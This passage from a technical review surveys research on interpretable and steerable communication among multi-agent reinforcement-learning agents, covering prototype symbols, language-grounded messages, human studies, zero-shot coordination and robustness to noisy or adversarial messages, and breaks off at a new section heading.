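Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, replaced one-hot vectors with prototypes. The speaker still picks one of a fixed number of symbols, using Gumbel-softmax, but sends that symbol's prototype, a vector stored in a table. Training with MADDPG adjusts both the prototypes and the speaker's choices. In a speaker-listener task with nine landmarks in fixed places, symbols for neighbouring landmarks ended up with similar vectors. Mixing up two neighbours loses little reward, so their vectors can be similar.

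Prototypes do not come with names, so Tucker and colleagues supplied them by adding a loss on a small set of labelled observations. This loss is the mean squared error between the message the speaker sends and the one it should send. They also tried filling the table with word embeddings, vectors from a language model that places words with similar meanings close together. Agents trained this way responded appropriately to English phrases they had never received. In a separate test, people used an agent's unlabelled symbols to pick out the right image, and did better with prototypes than with one-hot vectors. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, likewise found that people working with an agent learned its prototypes faster and better than one-hot symbols.

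Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, use prototypes without any human language. Their training minimises

L = L_RL + λ(t)(1.0 L_agents + 0.5 L_neighbours + 0.8 L_time + 0.3 L_proto + 0.2 L_inv),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and λ(t) grows during training. The first three terms in the brackets are contrastive losses, which pull a message vector m towards one vector, z⁺, and push it away from others:

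−log [exp(sim(m, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(m, z)/τ)].

Here sim measures similarity, and the sum covers z⁺ and the vectors to avoid. For example, if τ is 0.1 and m has a similarity of 0.9 to z⁺ and of 0.5 and 0.1 to two vectors to avoid, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.5 raises the loss to 4.0. In L_agents, z⁺ comes from another agent in a similar situation. In L_neighbours, it comes from a slowly changing copy of the network, and in L_time, from the same agent's state a few steps later. L_proto draws each message towards one of a limited set of prototypes, and L_inv keeps messages stable when observations are noisy.

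Abouelyazid and Hammad tested SCALE-COMM in a simulated warehouse. Its prototypes scored 0.87 out of 1 for how closely they matched the task categories, against 0.39 for the best of three general methods for learning representations without labels. A probe identified the task category 99.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best alternative. Without L_proto, the two scores fell to 0.39 and 88.4%. The robots made 37.2 deliveries per episode, against 35.3 for the best alternative, but results varied between episodes by about as much as this difference. In a goal-finding game, SCALE-COMM agents took about 120 steps, compared with about 140 for the best of four ungrounded communication methods.

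These scores show that the prototypes correspond to categories the researchers already had. Abouelyazid and Hammad suggest that a prototype might stand for "aisle blocked" or "delivery complete", but they did not ask anyone to read one. A more basic problem is that, according to the paper, the agents do not explicitly pass messages at run time. Each robot's policy uses the robot's own encoding of what it observes and of the tasks it could take. Because no listener receives a message, nobody can test whether the messages are faithful.

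### English sentences as targets

A more direct method is to give agents examples of human language. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a sender had to tell a receiver which of two images was the target. The researchers alternated this game with a labelling exercise that taught the sender the conventional names of objects. The pair still reached full coordination after 10,000 training trials, half of them rounds of the game. Many symbols now matched the conventional names, so people could read them directly.

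Labels for images are easy to find, but nobody has a large collection of what people would say in the middle of a predator-prey game. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used GPT-4 to produce one. Their method, LangGround, has four steps:

1. Several copies of GPT-4 play the task in a text version. At each step, each copy reads a description of what it observes and its teammates' last messages, then writes an action and a message, such as "I am moving to Room 5 to search for more bombs".
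2. An embedding model turns each message into a vector of 256 numbers, which the researchers store with the observation and action that went with it.
3. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents learn the task with an extra loss that pulls their message vectors towards the stored ones.
4. To read an agent's message, a person looks up the stored sentence whose vector is closest.

The combined loss is

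L = L_RL + λ Σ [1 − cos(c, e)],

where c is the agent's message and e is the stored vector for the same observation and action. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 in predator-prey and 10 in a harder task, USAR (urban search and rescue). In predator-prey, three predators have to reach a stationary prey on a 5 × 5 grid, seeing either the squares around them or only their own. In USAR, three agents search five rooms for bombs, and each agent has only two of the three colours of wire cutter they need.

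LangGround agents did about as well in predator-prey as the best ungrounded methods, and finished USAR in fewer steps. Over 100 episodes, grounding raised the cosine similarity between the agents' messages and GPT-4's by about 0.8 in each task. Li and colleagues also compared the sentence they had looked up for each message with the one GPT-4 wrote in the same situation. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many words and short word sequences two texts share, and found gains of 0.42 to 0.52. They did not measure ungrounded agents' messages, but assumed these would score no better than chance.

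The lookup returns a fluent sentence even for a random vector, because every vector has a nearest sentence in the store and GPT-4 wrote them all. Fluency is therefore no evidence that a translation is right. BLEU is also a weak check on accuracy. "Converging on prey location at (1,3)" and "Converging on prey location at (3,1)" differ only in the square, which is the one thing a teammate needs to know. If the coordinates count as one word, the standard formula gives the pair a BLEU of 0.76, higher than any average Li and colleagues report.

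Their results contain such a case. They removed four prey positions from training and then examined the messages agents sent when the prey appeared there. Messages about a prey at (1,1) had an average BLEU of 0.41, even though the example sentence gives its position as (1,0). The average was only 0.27 for a prey at (1,3), where the example names the right square.

Li and colleagues argue that the agents did more than memorize which sentence goes with each observation. On a 10 × 10 grid, they gave agents descriptions for only some of the states and measured cosine similarity in the rest. It was 0.67 when the descriptions covered 75% of states, but fell to 0.30 at 50% and 0.19 at 25%, which suggests that the agents can fill in missing descriptions only when most states have one.

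The LangGround paper also plots the message vectors and finds clusters that correspond to particular observations. One cluster came from agents at (0,3) that could not see the prey, and the closest sentence was "moving down from (0, 3)". *Translating Neuralese* (2017) had criticised early work for relying on a similar analysis, in which researchers cluster the states that produce similar messages and assign meanings to the clusters by hand. LangGround assigns the meanings by lookup instead, but two well-chosen clusters do not show how often the translations are correct.

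Even a correct translation may not be faithful to what the listener uses. If a message vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its sentence's vector, it has a component of length 0.8 along the sentence's direction and a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to it. A listener could act entirely on the perpendicular component, which the translation ignores. The listener also receives the average of the agents' vectors, as in CommNet, rather than the separate vectors that the researchers translate.

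### Shorter messages with the same sentences

A LangGround message takes 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits, which is a lot for "moving down from (0, 3)". Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, also use sentences from GPT-4, but their agents send 32 bits per step. Their system, GLC, minimises

L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra.

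L_policy is the reinforcement-learning loss. The other three terms shape the messages:

- L_recon = ‖h − ĥ‖² trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. The first turns the 128 numbers h that represent the agent's observation into a discrete message, and the second tries to recover h from the message. The straight-through estimator carries gradients past the discrete step.
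- L_align = 1 − cos(m, e) is LangGround's loss. Because the message is now discrete, another network first converts it into a vector m of 256 numbers.
- L_contra is a contrastive loss. It makes a message similar to those that other agents send within five steps in the same episode, and different from messages in other episodes.

The table shows the average number of steps Du and colleagues' agent teams took to finish; fewer is better. IC3Net is roughly LangGround without the language. aeComm trains messages to preserve the agent's observation, and VQ-VIB learns a limited set of symbols.

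| System | Bits per step | Predator-prey, nearby squares visible | Predator-prey, own square only | USAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| IC3Net | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| aeComm | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| No communication | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

GLC was the fastest in all three, though aeComm used slightly fewer bits in total. The figure for VQ-VIB looks too high, because Li and colleagues gave it 58 symbols, and choosing one of 58 takes only 6 bits. If Du and colleagues used the same setting, VQ-VIB sent the shortest messages of any system that communicated.

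GLC's messages had cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.87 with GPT-4's and BLEU scores of 0.51 to 0.65. Du and colleagues report that these scores beat LangGround's in every task. But the LangGround scores they list almost exactly match those Li and colleagues published, except that the two versions of predator-prey appear to be swapped. When the scores are swapped back, GLC still leads, but its BLEU lead in the version where predators can see nearby squares shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, well within the margin of error.

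Du and colleagues also trained GLC without L_align, an ungrounded comparison that Li and colleagues left out. Cosine similarity dropped to 0.06 and BLEU to 0.04. The high scores of grounded agents therefore don't come only from the stock phrases that GPT-4's messages share, but they still don't show whether a message names the right square.

GLC widens the gap between readable and faithful to what the listener uses in one respect. A person reads a message through the network that turns it into the vector m, but the listener's policy doesn't use m and processes the same 32 bits through separate layers. The translating network is therefore much like a probe, because it can recover a correct sentence from the message while the listener relies on something else in those bits.

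### Agents that describe what they see

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the translation step by having agents send words. Their system, LAMARL, uses a small language that the researchers designed. A set of rules, which they call an oracle, describes any observation in this language. In predator-prey, it gives the position of each visible prey as "North", "South", "East", "West" or "Center", or a combination like "North East". Other tasks add words for objects and colours. The agents have the oracle's descriptions during training but write their own messages afterwards.

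The loss has four terms:

L = β₁L_π + β₂L_V + β₃L_capt + β₄L_CLIP.

L_π and L_V train the policy and the central critic by MAPPO. The weights β change during training so that all four parts improve at a similar rate. L_capt teaches the agent to speak:

L_capt = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | o, t₀, …, tₖ₋₁),

where p is the probability the agent gives to the correct next word tₖ, given its observation o and the words before it. If the right description is "North East" and the agent gives "North" a probability of 0.8 and then "East" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91.

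The L_CLIP loss trains language understanding. One network encodes descriptions and another encodes the agents' combined observations. Training raises the cosine similarity between matching descriptions and observations, and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested LAMARL on two predator-prey games, a foraging game, a task where two agents must find landmarks of the same colour, and a version of Simple Reference, in which each agent knows the other's target. They compared it with agents that send unconstrained vectors, agents whose vectors must preserve their observations, and agents trained with LangGround's loss. Over seven runs per method, LAMARL performed best by the end of training on all five tasks and learned fastest on three. The LangGround agents usually came second, but their messages contained only 4 numbers instead of the original 256, so this is not a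 fair test of full-size LangGround.

LAMARL's messages averaged 1.19 words, with each word sent as one integer. The other methods sent two or four real numbers per message. At 32 bits per number, LAMARL's messages averaged 38 bits, compared with 64 or 128 for the other methods. A code designed for LAMARL's small vocabulary would need far fewer bits.

The researchers also put trained predators in an empty environment, inserted "north", "south", "east" or "west" as a message, and compared each predator's moves with those it made without a message. The predators generally became more likely to move in the direction named. The effect of "west" was less clear because these predators already tended to move west, and the researchers measured the change relative to the original probability. An increase of 0.1 is a 20% rise from 0.5 but a 100% rise from 0.1.

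This is good evidence that listeners use the words in their ordinary sense. Hidden content is also less of a worry than with vectors, because the speaker sends only a word or two and learns its words by imitating the oracle. However, the test covered only four single words in an empty grid, not longer descriptions or messages that conflict with what the listener sees.

### Showing only the subject

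*Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication via Information Gating* (2025) holds that forcing agents to use human-like language can hinder learning or performance, so it leaves the agents' code as it is and shows people what each message is about. A model links each term, such as an object's name, to the parts of the observation that describe it. The agent learns which parts to pass to the channel and masks the rest.

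The observation o is multiplied element by element by a mask g of ones and zeros, and the message is some function of the result. If a predator's mask keeps only what the predator sees of the prey, a person knows that the message concerns the prey, but not whether it gives the prey's position, its distance or something else.

A person learns only a limited amount from the mask, but with more certainty than from a translation. If the mask stays the same and the message depends only on the current observation, changing a masked feature cannot change the message, whereas LangGround's loss only encourages messages to resemble human language. The mask can still leak information, because the agent chooses it after seeing the whole observation. An agent with four possible masks can send up to two bits through its choice alone. The mask also does not show whether the listener uses the message, so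 this approach does not make the message faithful, even though people can read its subject.

### Whether readability costs performance

In Du and colleagues' results and LAMARL's, the readable systems performed best and also sent short messages. This seems to contradict the "fundamental trilemma" that Du and colleagues describe between performance, short messages and readability. But the grounded agents had extra help. They learned from GPT-4's play or from rules that pick out what matters, while the ungrounded agents had to discover what matters from reward.

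Li and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, explaining that LangGround's loss also guides the agents' actions by rewarding them for imitating the GPT-4 agents. Similarly, in Toquebiau and colleagues' comparisons, agents that learned to describe their observations but could not send messages did better than agents with neither language nor messages. Among agents that received the oracle's perfect descriptions, those that had also learned the language did better. Part of LAMARL's gain therefore comes from what agents learn about their observations by describing them, whether or not anyone receives the descriptions.

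A thought experiment separates the effect of readability from that of this extra teaching. Suppose the researchers replaced every word in LAMARL's training with its own number, so that "North" became "symbol 7". The agents start with no knowledge of English, so they would learn and perform exactly as before, but a person without the key could not read their messages. Using human words instead of arbitrary symbols therefore doesn't affect LAMARL's performance. The language can reduce performance only if it leaves out something the team needs or has no short way to express it.

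LAMARL's tasks make that unlikely. Toquebiau and colleagues designed the language to describe only what is important for each task, and a few facts about position and colour are usually enough. In predator-prey on an 18 × 18 grid, naming the exact square of a prey takes log₂ 324 = 8.3 bits. Five direction words and their four combinations make nine regions, and naming one of them takes 3.2 bits. If the regions are equal, each contains 36 squares. A predator sees 25 squares at a time, so it can go to the right region and see most of it. In this task, agents that sent their raw observations left nothing out but did worse than agents that used the language, so a good summary was easier to learn from.

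Precision seems to matter more in the task with two landmarks of the same colour. LAMARL performed poorly there early in training, and agents with unconstrained vectors nearly matched it by the end. Tucker and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to fixed symbols when they placed landmarks at random in a continuous space. Agents that sent real numbers scored −97.8, compared with −113.6 for those with prototypes and −111.8 for those with one-hot symbols. A fixed set of symbols divides the space into a fixed number of areas, so the listener can only get roughly to the right place.

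In Karten and colleagues' comparison, which used no extra teaching from language, prototypes also did modestly worse than continuous vectors. On a medium version of the junction task, cars succeeded 95.9% of the time with prototypes and 99.7% with continuous vectors, and training took 927 epochs with prototypes, compared with 675 for continuous vectors. On the easy version, cars succeeded 99.3% of the time with either.

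Du and colleagues also varied λ_A, the weight on matching GPT-4's sentences. In predator-prey, teams were fastest at a weight of 0.5. When predators could see only their own square, they took 9.94 steps at a weight of 0.1, 9.62 at 0.5 and 10.21 at 1. In USAR, the highest weight was best, with teams taking 20.85 steps compared with 22.63 at the lowest. Some grounding helped in every case, but too much slowed teams in predator-prey, the simpler task.

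Du and colleagues' evidence on message length is weaker. Raising λ_R gradually during training, instead of fixing it, reduced the steps from 9.62 to 8.71, the total bits from 307.8 to 278.7 and BLEU from 0.65 to 0.62. Each bit total is 32 times the number of steps, so the total fell because the agents finished sooner, not because their messages got shorter. These totals therefore don't support the conclusion that the agents learned a more compressed code.

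All of these languages also express a narrow range of content. LAMARL's language describes only what an agent observes. Li and colleagues look up stored messages by a single agent's observation and action, so they expect the messages to miss beliefs, intentions and requests that depend on the rest of the team. They propose asking the language model for messages during training instead. Messages that included such content would be longer, and no one has yet shown whether agents could learn them without losing performance.

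### Who read the messages

Most of these studies measured readability without a reader.

| Work | Source of human language | How researchers measured readability | Did people take part? | Did researchers choose messages to test the listener? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | Labelled examples and word embeddings | People identified images from symbols | Yes | Yes, with new English phrases |
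| Abouelyazid and Hammad | None | Match with task categories; a probe | No | No, since no listener receives messages |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4's messages | Cosine and BLEU | No | No, but agents worked with a GPT-4 partner |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4's messages | Cosine and BLEU | No | No, but agents worked with a GPT-4 partner |
| Toquebiau and colleagues | Rules written by the researchers | Messages are words by design | No | Yes, with four direction words |

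A language model may be a poor substitute for a person, though a convenient one. GPT-4 wrote the sentences that LangGround and GLC agents learned to match, so a GPT-4 partner is unusually likely to understand the agents' messages. Karten and colleagues note that agents trained to communicate in natural language often do worse with people than with other agents. They also cite studies, using *Ms. Pac-Man* and a simple strategy game, in which people who saw visual explanations of an agent's choices predicted its next action no better than chance.

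An experiment could test whether LangGround's translations are faithful. After training, researchers would replace each message vector with the exact vector of its nearest sentence and rerun the same episodes. If the team took more steps, the original vectors must have carried information missing from the sentences, or the listeners must have depended on the exact form of those vectors. If the team took the same number of steps, the researchers could edit the sentence, for example by moving the prey from (1,3) to (3,1), and check whether the listener heads for the new square. For GLC, they could look for two different 32-bit messages with the same translation and check whether the listener responds the same way to both.

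People could take part in the same experiment. They would read the translated message, see what the listener sees and predict the listener's next move. A control group would do the same without the message. If the message the listener received improves people's predictions, and a message from another episode does not, then people can read the message and it gives them accurate information about what the listener will do.

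## Steering agents through the channel and giving them new partners

People who can decode a team's messages may also be able to instruct its agents by sending messages themselves. Control through the channel means that a person or another program sends a message and the listener reliably does what it stands for. In the speaker-listener task, for example, a person could take the speaker's place and send symbol 1 to bring the listener to the red landmark.

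Steering agents through the channel works only if the listener acts on messages and the sender knows what they mean to the listener. The listener must also respond to messages from new senders and in new situations the same way it did in training.

### Do listeners follow inserted messages?

Some agents can be steered by messages inserted into their channel. The treasure hunters in Eccles and colleagues' experiment headed for the tunnel that an inserted symbol stood for, and LAMARL's predators tended to move north after the word "north". Both results are averages, so a predator that has become more likely to go north may still go east.

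Two features of LAMARL's design may complicate steering its agents. Toquebiau and colleagues join all the agents' messages into a single broadcast, so in a working team an inserted word arrives together with the teammates' words. The network that processes the broadcast also has a memory, so if a person sends "north" and then corrects it to "south", the first word may still affect the listener's moves.

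A message also works as a report rather than an order. A listener goes to the red landmark after symbol 1 because doing so earned reward when the speaker's reports were true, not because training rewarded obedience itself. A listener that can see prey to the south may well ignore a message that points north.

*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) trains agents directly to follow instructions. Each training episode pairs a randomly chosen sub-task with a vector for a sentence describing it, and the agents are rewarded for doing that sub-task. After training, a recurrent network tracks which sub-task the command calls for, and each robot carries it out using its own observations and its neighbours' messages. Commands have a separate input from the robots' messages, so a person can give them without knowing the code the robots use among themselves.

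### Why separately trained teams misunderstand each other

Suppose two teams learn a task with a single choice between a red and a blue landmark, each equally likely to be the target. The reward is 1 for choosing the target and 0 otherwise.

| | Speaker's symbol for red | Speaker's symbol for blue | Listener's choice after 1 | Listener's choice after 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1 | 2 | Red | Blue |
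| Team B | 2 | 1 | Blue | Red |

Both teams always earn 1. If team A's speaker works with team B's listener, the listener always goes to the wrong landmark and they earn 0, less than the 0.5 they would average by guessing. Training favours neither code, so if many teams learn separately, about half of the mixed pairs will earn 1 and the rest will earn 0.

In this example, a person could repair a mixed pair by swapping the two symbols. In Chauhan and Bera's experiment with an aerial observer and a ground vehicle, relabelling recovered little of the success lost when partners came from different training runs. Their theory had predicted that the best codes would differ only in their labels, perhaps with different labels in different situations. But they conclude with 95% confidence that the best relabelling they could construct leaves at least 77% of the loss, so a relabelled pair would succeed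 no more than about 34% of the time, compared with 98% for partners that trained together.

Their test of situation-specific relabelling is weaker, because they had to estimate two of the four relabellings from only about nine and two steps of data respectively. But a dictionary made for one team is clearly not enough to steer another. According to Chen and colleagues, learned protocols are usually tied to one environment and reward, and are brittle when the team's members change.

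Agents do somewhat better with new partners trained by the same method. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired predators from different training runs. Predators trained with the paper's contrastive method, CACL, scored −17.2 on average with partners from other CACL runs, and between −24.6 and −28.8 with partners from three other methods, including DIAL. The paper describes even its best results with new partners as far from optimal.

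### Agreeing on a code during the episode

Researchers can train agents to work out a new code with each partner they meet, so that strangers don't need to have learned the same one. Dylan Cope and Nandi Schoots do this in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*. Their game has three items and five symbols. In each of the first three steps, a teacher and a student both see the same item, and the teacher sends a symbol. The teacher then sees one of the items, which the student can't see, and sends one more symbol. The student has to name that item.

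If the student has received symbol 4 with item A, 1 with item B and 5 with item C, a final 1 should mean B. Agents trained in the ordinary way do not learn to infer this from the three demonstrations, which are redundant when partners always use the same code. Instead, the agents store a fixed code in their weights.

Cope and Schoots tried two ways of making fixed codes useless:

- With channel permutation, the channel relabels the symbols at random at the start of each episode and keeps that relabelling until the end. The same symbol from the teacher always reaches the student as the same symbol within an episode, but not in the next one.
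- With message mutation, the channel replaces individual symbols at random during the demonstrations. The teacher sees what the student received and has to use the altered code in the final message.

The researchers then switched off the randomisation and paired agents that had not trained together. The table also shows how well each agent handled codes it had not chosen, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure this for the student, they used an artificial teacher with a random code.

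| Training | Correct answers with strangers | Student follows a random code | Teacher follows a random code | Teacher gives each item its own symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation of all five symbols | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutation with probability 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Mutation of every symbol | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

Without randomisation, agents paired with new partners did little better than the 0.33 expected from guessing. When the channel mutated every symbol, both agents learned to follow a random code, but the teacher never learned to produce a good one because the channel always replaced its symbols with different ones. With permutation, the teacher can always use the same code, so only the student has to adapt.

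The results with the artificial teacher matter most for control because they suggest that a person could choose any three symbols, demonstrate each once and then use them to direct the student, without learning a code the agents invented.

The main obstacle to message mutation is that both agents must observe something the speaker can use to demonstrate what its symbols mean. In the speaker-listener task, the listener never sees the target's colour, so the speaker cannot give such a demonstration. If the channel swapped the symbols at random in the two-landmark example, the symbols would carry no information and the pair would earn 0.5. Message mutation also requires the designers to know which steps are demonstrations, because they add training goals that reward agents for keeping to the demonstrated code. Cope and Schoots acknowledge that randomisation may be difficult to apply to an arbitrary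 channel.

### Giving strangers a reason to choose the same code

Permuting every symbol is a special case of other-play, a method that trains agents to cooperate with partners who may have swapped any labels that are interchangeable in the task. Agents trained this way avoid conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice, which protects them from misunderstandings. But if all the symbols are interchangeable and there is no time for demonstrations, the agents can't use the symbols to communicate.

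A task can favor one code over another if symbols carry different penalties and some meanings are more common than others. Suppose sending symbol 1 carries a penalty of 0.1 and symbol 2 a penalty of 0.3, and the target is red 70% of the time and blue otherwise. Using symbol 1 for red gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16, while the opposite code gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. Both codes identify the target perfectly, but the first has the lower penalty, so two teams will understand each other if each finds it. If red and blue were equally common, both codes would average 0.2 and the task would favor neither.

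*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) tested this idea by making some messages take more energy than others. Separately trained speakers developed similar codes. But in a task where several messages took the same energy, strangers did substantially worse than training partners, and only slightly better than strangers trained without an energy penalty. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) also relies on messages that take energy to send and on uneven frequencies. It improves on other-play by learning which labels are interchangeable instead of needing the designer to list them.

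These methods aim for zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents have to succeed at their first meeting. The paper on quasi-equivalence defines the task as finding a learning algorithm whose agents can do this with one another. Success on this test does not show whether a person or an agent from another laboratory could steer the agents, because neither was trained by that algorithm. CACL's agents, for example, scored much lower with partners trained by other methods.

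Ad hoc teamwork is the broader problem of working with any unfamiliar partner. In *CooT* (2025), a Transformer adapts to a new partner after a few interactions, without further training. Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train a set of policies for different kinds of partner. Their agent infers its teammate's intentions and then selects the most suitable policy. They tested it in *Overcooked*, a game in which players prepare meals together.

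*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) presents MATE, a method that encourages agents to direct their visual attention to the same conspicuous objects. An unfamiliar partner can see these objects too, so the agents depend less on conventions from their own training. Benintendi and colleagues report that this consistently improved coordination with unknown partners. All three methods help agents adapt to what a partner does, which is different from understanding an unfamiliar symbol.

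### People who send and receive the agents' symbols

Karten and colleagues tested whether people could learn a code that agents had developed among themselves. In the game, a parent had to find a lost child on a grid within 20 steps, and the child could send one symbol for its location. Each participant played with a trained agent, 20 times as the parent and 20 times as the child. The researchers recruited 106 people online and removed 30 who did not finish or failed an attention check.

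People playing the child received no explanation of the symbols. They chose from a panel of numbered buttons and then watched a replay of where the agent had gone. Half the participants used prototypes, which are symbols whose vectors lie close together if they refer to nearby places, and the others used one-hot symbols.

Teams took an average of 12.74 steps with prototypes and 13.64 with one-hot symbols. The difference came mainly from the trials in which the person sent the message, where the averages were 13.09 and 14.54, but it was not significant when the person received the message. Karten and colleagues suggest that a person who misreads a message keeps exploring, while an agent that receives a wrong message does not.

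The layout of the buttons probably explains much of the prototypes' advantage over one-hot symbols. Prototype buttons that were close together on the screen tended to stand for nearby parts of the grid. The one-hot buttons had the same layout, but the researchers shuffled which symbol went where. People never saw the vectors, so the experiment shows that a meaningful arrangement makes a code easier to learn. There was no condition in which the child sent nothing, so the experiment did not measure how much control people gained overall.

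A second experiment examined how often agents should send messages to people. Karten (2023), in *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, reports results for 126 of the 142 people recruited and excluded the rest. Each participant drove one car through a junction with five to nine agent-driven cars, choosing at every step whether to go or brake. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the squares where other cars were likely to be.

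| How often agents sent messages | Trips without a collision | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| About 50% of steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| About 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

People did better with fewer messages. Karten treats reaction time as a sign of mental workload and suggests that constant messages overload people, while very rare ones are hard to remember. The statistical tests treat 2,408 trips as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them, so the differences are less certain than the reported significance implies. The experiment also provides little evidence about control, because the participants saw a translation instead of the code and another program handled their outgoing messages.

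### Instructions in ordinary language

Learning an agent's symbols is impractical for a person who works with it only briefly. Grounded training can give agents a human vocabulary, but people will phrase the same instruction in many ways. A large language model could interpret these variations, but may be too slow for a warning such as "don't turn left; a child just stepped out".

Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues propose a faster method in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). It has two stages:

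1. Language-model agents generate many differently worded messages for the task. A standard sentence model turns each message into a long vector, and an autoencoder learns to compress that vector into a few numbers.
2. A reinforcement-learning agent trains with those few numbers as an extra input. A scripted partner, which has information the agent lacks, picks messages from a fixed set.

After training, a new message goes through the same encoder. If "danger on your left" and "stay away from the left side" produce similar numbers, the agent can respond to the second phrase even if it trained only with the first.

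Srikanth and colleagues tested this in two games. In *Lunar Lander*, the agent must land a spacecraft while avoiding danger zones it cannot see, and the messages describe where the zones are. In *Merge*, the agent drives on a motorway, and the messages indicate which side another vehicle is about to join from. The encoder reduced messages to 2 numbers in *Lunar Lander* and 32 in *Merge*.

With messages, including ones in unfamiliar wording, the average score rose from −7.40 to −3.36 in *Lunar Lander* and from 13.98 to 18.17 in *Merge*. Both gains are statistically significant but modest compared with the variation between episodes, at 0.47 and 0.31 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random episode with messages would beat a random one without them about 63% of the time in *Lunar Lander* and 59% in *Merge*.

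The results support the claim that agents can use new phrasings, but they don't show how reliably an agent follows any one of them. The most useful test of control would be to replace "left" with "right" in an otherwise identical message and see whether the agent changes course. The method could be weak here, because the autoencoder is trained to rebuild the sentence vector, and two sentences that differ in one decisive word may have very similar vectors. Srikanth and colleagues have not yet tested new danger zones or human partners. Their scripted sender was always right, and they leave filtering noisy or misleading messages to future work.

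### What messages, rewards, limits and overrides guarantee

Sending a message is one way to influence a trained team, but it gives the weakest guarantee. The main alternatives act on other parts of the system.

| Intervention | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | One of the listener's inputs | Whether and how the listener responds |
| Change the reward and retrain | What training favours | What the new policy does in any particular situation |
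| Limit the channel | Which messages can get through | What agents do with those messages, or without them |
| Override the environment action | The action that the agent carries out | What follows from it |

Changing the reward has no effect until the agents have trained on it, and even then it does not guarantee the intended result. Karten and colleagues tried to hold agents to a message budget by adding a penalty that depended on how far an agent was from its budget, how that distance was changing and how much had accumulated. With a budget of 50%, agents sent messages 58.8% of the time on the easy junction and 44.5% on the medium junction. The penalty worked only with carefully chosen settings.

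A limit built into the channel, such as one bit per step, is stricter because it applies however the agents were trained. In a later system, Karten identified symbols that conveyed nothing useful and had the program block them. This removed 20% to 60% of messages without lowering performance. The block guarantees that those symbols do not reach a listener, but it does not guarantee that performance will stay the same in another task.

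Overriding an action is the only one of the four that determines what an agent does at a given step. Suppose a separate controller makes a car brake whenever an obstacle is less than ten metres ahead. The car then brakes even if its policy chose to accelerate, and regardless of the messages it received. This guarantee holds only if the controller's sensors work and its rule is right. Braking may also cause a collision with the car behind, particularly if that car has just received a message that the first one is about to drive on.

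## What happens when messages are lost, noisy or false

In most of the experiments described so far, listeners received exactly what speakers sent, and every speaker had trained to help the team. Real radio links distort, delay and drop messages, and an attacker may change them or take control of an agent sending them.

### Four ways a message can fail

Each kind of failure leaves the agents with different information, and studies differ in how much they assume an adversary knows.

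| Failure | What the listener receives | What the agents know | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A distorted message, or one with masked symbols | The listener can see masked symbols but not other distortions; the speaker sees neither | No adversary |
| Loss or delay | Nothing, or an old message | The listener can notice a gap if it expects a message at every step; the speaker cannot | No adversary |
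| Alteration in transit | A false message in place of a true one | The listener does not know which messages are false | In the worst case, everything, including the listener's network |
| Misleading teammate | A false message from a genuine sender | Teammates do not know which agent is malicious | What the malicious agent observes and receives |

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, study an attacker that can replace fewer than half of the messages an agent receives at each step with anything it likes. They point out that encrypting the channel does not help if the attacker controls a sender.

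*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) models a teammate that sends misleading messages. This agent moves as it did before and changes only its messages, so its movements do not reveal that it is malicious. In this model, it cannot see inside its teammates' networks, and malicious agents do not coordinate with one another.

Agents can detect messages altered in transit by comparing copies. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents exchange the parameters they are learning, and each agent passes on what its neighbours sent. Each agent therefore receives the same information by several routes and can cross-check the copies, as long as few routes are compromised. Discarding only extreme values would miss false values within the normal range, which still bias the result. Comparing copies would not expose a teammate that sends the same falsehood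 to everyone.

### Codes that survive missing symbols

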